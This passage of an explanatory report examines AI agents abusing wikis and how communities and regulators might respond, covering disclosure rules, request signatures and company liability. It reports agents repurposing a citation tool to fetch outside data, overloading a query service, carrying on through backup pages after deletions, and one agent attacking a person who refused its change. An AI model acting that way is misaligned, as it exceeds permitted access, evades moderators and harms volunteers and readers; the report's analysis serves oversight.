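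Almost all the edits were tests on pages that ordinary readers don't see. Some changed the configuration of a citation tool, apparently so that agents could fetch data from other sites through it. Agents also tried and failed to misuse Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the Foundation hosts, for a similar purpose. The agents made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service, which may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no sign that the agents had compromised its systems or data, or had used its sites to coordinate.

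The edits did little harm, and some might have been unremarkable as test edits if a known operator had made them openly. Changing the citation tool was more serious, and so was the traffic, because an overloaded server can shut out human readers. *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Deckelmann told readers she was also concerned about the effort it took to investigate and attribute the activity. The Foundation has engineers and a security team to do that work, while a teacher who runs a chemistry wiki does not.

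### Which assumptions failed

Wikipedia's bot rules assume that a bot has a known operator, works fast enough to attract attention, and stops when someone blocks it.

| Case | How people learned who ran it | Pace | What happened after a block, ban or deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| TomWikiAssist | The agent gave a name and Jacobs later confirmed it | Several articles in about a week | Editing stopped, but the complaints moved to its blog |
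| r/changemyview | The researchers told the moderators | Around ten comments a day over several accounts | Nothing changed, because the experiment was over |
| matplotlib | The operator made contact anonymously | One proposed change | The agent attacked the person who had refused it |
| DseWiki | Outside researchers traced the traffic | Up to 13,000 edits in a week | Agents carried on using backup pages |

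The rules also depend on operators caring about their accounts. Magioladitis had years of work and an administrator's powers to lose, which gave the Arbitration Committee leverage. Jacobs lost only an account about a week old. The Zurich researchers no longer needed their accounts, and OpenAI's agents had no reputation on DseWiki to protect.

Blocking TomWikiAssist still achieved most of what Wikipedia needed, because it stopped the agent from editing articles, and a blog post did not damage the encyclopedia. On DseWiki, the moderator's deletions did not stop the agents at all.

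### Do communities need new rules?

Some Wikipedia editors thought the existing rule on bot-like editing was enough. Relying on it is practical because volunteers can apply it without finding out whether they are dealing with an agent or a person. One editor saw "no meaningful difference in how we proceed" between an agent and a person pretending to be one.

Others replied that a rule about fast or large-scale editing would not cover an agent that copies a person's pace and volume. They were right, but Wikipedia's approval requirement has no minimum speed, so an agent that makes one edit a day without a person deciding on it is still an unapproved bot. Editors therefore had grounds to block TomWikiAssist before they adopted anything new. They found it because its writing revealed that it was an AI, and it then confirmed this. A more careful operator could have prevented both, and no rewording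 of the rule would help editors notice such an agent.

Banning generated text gives reviewers a simpler test, since they can remove the text without proving that an agent worked alone. Hannah Clover, an editor, praised the March guideline for being simple and clear, while another editor, David Lovett, thought it wasn't strict enough. The main objection is that nobody can enforce a ban reliably. If 50 of every 1,000 new articles are generated, and reviewers spot 80 per cent of these but wrongly suspect 1 per cent of the rest, they will flag 40 generated articles and about ten that people wrote. One accusation in five would be false, and many of those wrongly accused would be newcomers, whom Wikipedia already has trouble keeping. A ban on generated articles also doesn't address agents that pass messages on a practice page or overload a server.

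Requiring disclosure takes less effort and leaves room for useful agents. It also makes the offence easy to define, because an operator who hides an agent has broken the rule even if everything the agent writes is accurate. But it draws scrutiny to the operators who comply. The notice on TomWikiAssist's user page confirmed the grounds for blocking it, while an agent that disclosed nothing might have gone on editing. A community that wants disclosure has to offer something in return, such as a quick answer to a small request or a practice area where agents can work openly.

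### Proving who runs an agent

According to Greig, the Wikimedia Foundation wants AI companies to run their systems so that site owners can easily identify them and choose how those systems interact with their sites, which goes further than a notice on a user page.

Digital signatures could show a site which company an agent belongs to. A company would publish a public key and keep the matching private key secret. Its network would use the private key to sign each request its agents send, and a site could check the signature against the public key. Nobody else could produce a valid signature, so a site could trust it more than an account name such as "OpenAIResearcher", which anyone could choose. The site could then limit or refuse that company's agents, or contact the company about them. Web Bot Auth, a standard proposed in 2025, works roughly like this. The company's network would have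 to add the signature outside the agent's control, because an agent looking for a way around a restriction could otherwise leave it off.

This would have helped the moderator of DseWiki if the wiki's old software could check signatures, or if someone else checked them for it. It would have helped less with TomWikiAssist, because OpenClaw runs on equipment the operator chooses and its requests to Wikipedia don't have to pass through Anthropic's network. Jacobs would have had to obtain and use his own key.

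Sites would also have to decide what to do with unsigned requests. Refusing them would shut out ordinary readers and editors, but accepting them would let an operator who uses residential proxies pass as a person by not signing. Making every human editor prove their identity would close that gap, but it would end the pseudonymous editing that protects people who write about dangerous subjects. Signatures are therefore a good way to hold a company to account when it is willing or legally required to identify its agents, but they don't identify anyone who is determined to hide.

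### Holding the company responsible

OpenAI was in effect the operator of the agents on DseWiki, because it built them, set their tasks and could switch them off. Under Wikipedia's approach to bots, it would be responsible for everything they did, even if no one at the company intended it. Greig reports that at a Senate hearing around the end of September 2026, members of both parties raised the idea of making AI companies liable for the damage their agents cause.

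Responsibility is harder to assign when a company supplies only the model. By Wikipedia's standard, Jacobs is responsible for TomWikiAssist because Jacobs, not Anthropic, chose to send it to Wikipedia. But if an operator is anonymous, as in the matplotlib case, the model's supplier may be the only party able to trace them. A reasonable minimum would be for suppliers to investigate complaints and cut off customers whose agents keep ignoring a site's refusal.

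Liability may not help small sites much, even when the culprit is clear. The owner of a chemistry wiki would have to find the edits, link them to a company and put a price on a few hours of cleaning up. Few people would go to court over that. Greig reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in an October 2026 interview with Politico that people should put up with "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. That argument would be stronger if the companies paid for the clean-up, but volunteers now do that work after tests that mainly benefit OpenAI.

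Reporting rules could reduce the amount of investigation needed. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not have covered these events. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the German wiki but would not say when.

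A report to a regulator also leaves moderators not knowing why somebody keeps recreating the pages they delete. A company that finds its agents on someone else's site could write to the owner straight away, list the accounts and pages involved, and offer to clean up.
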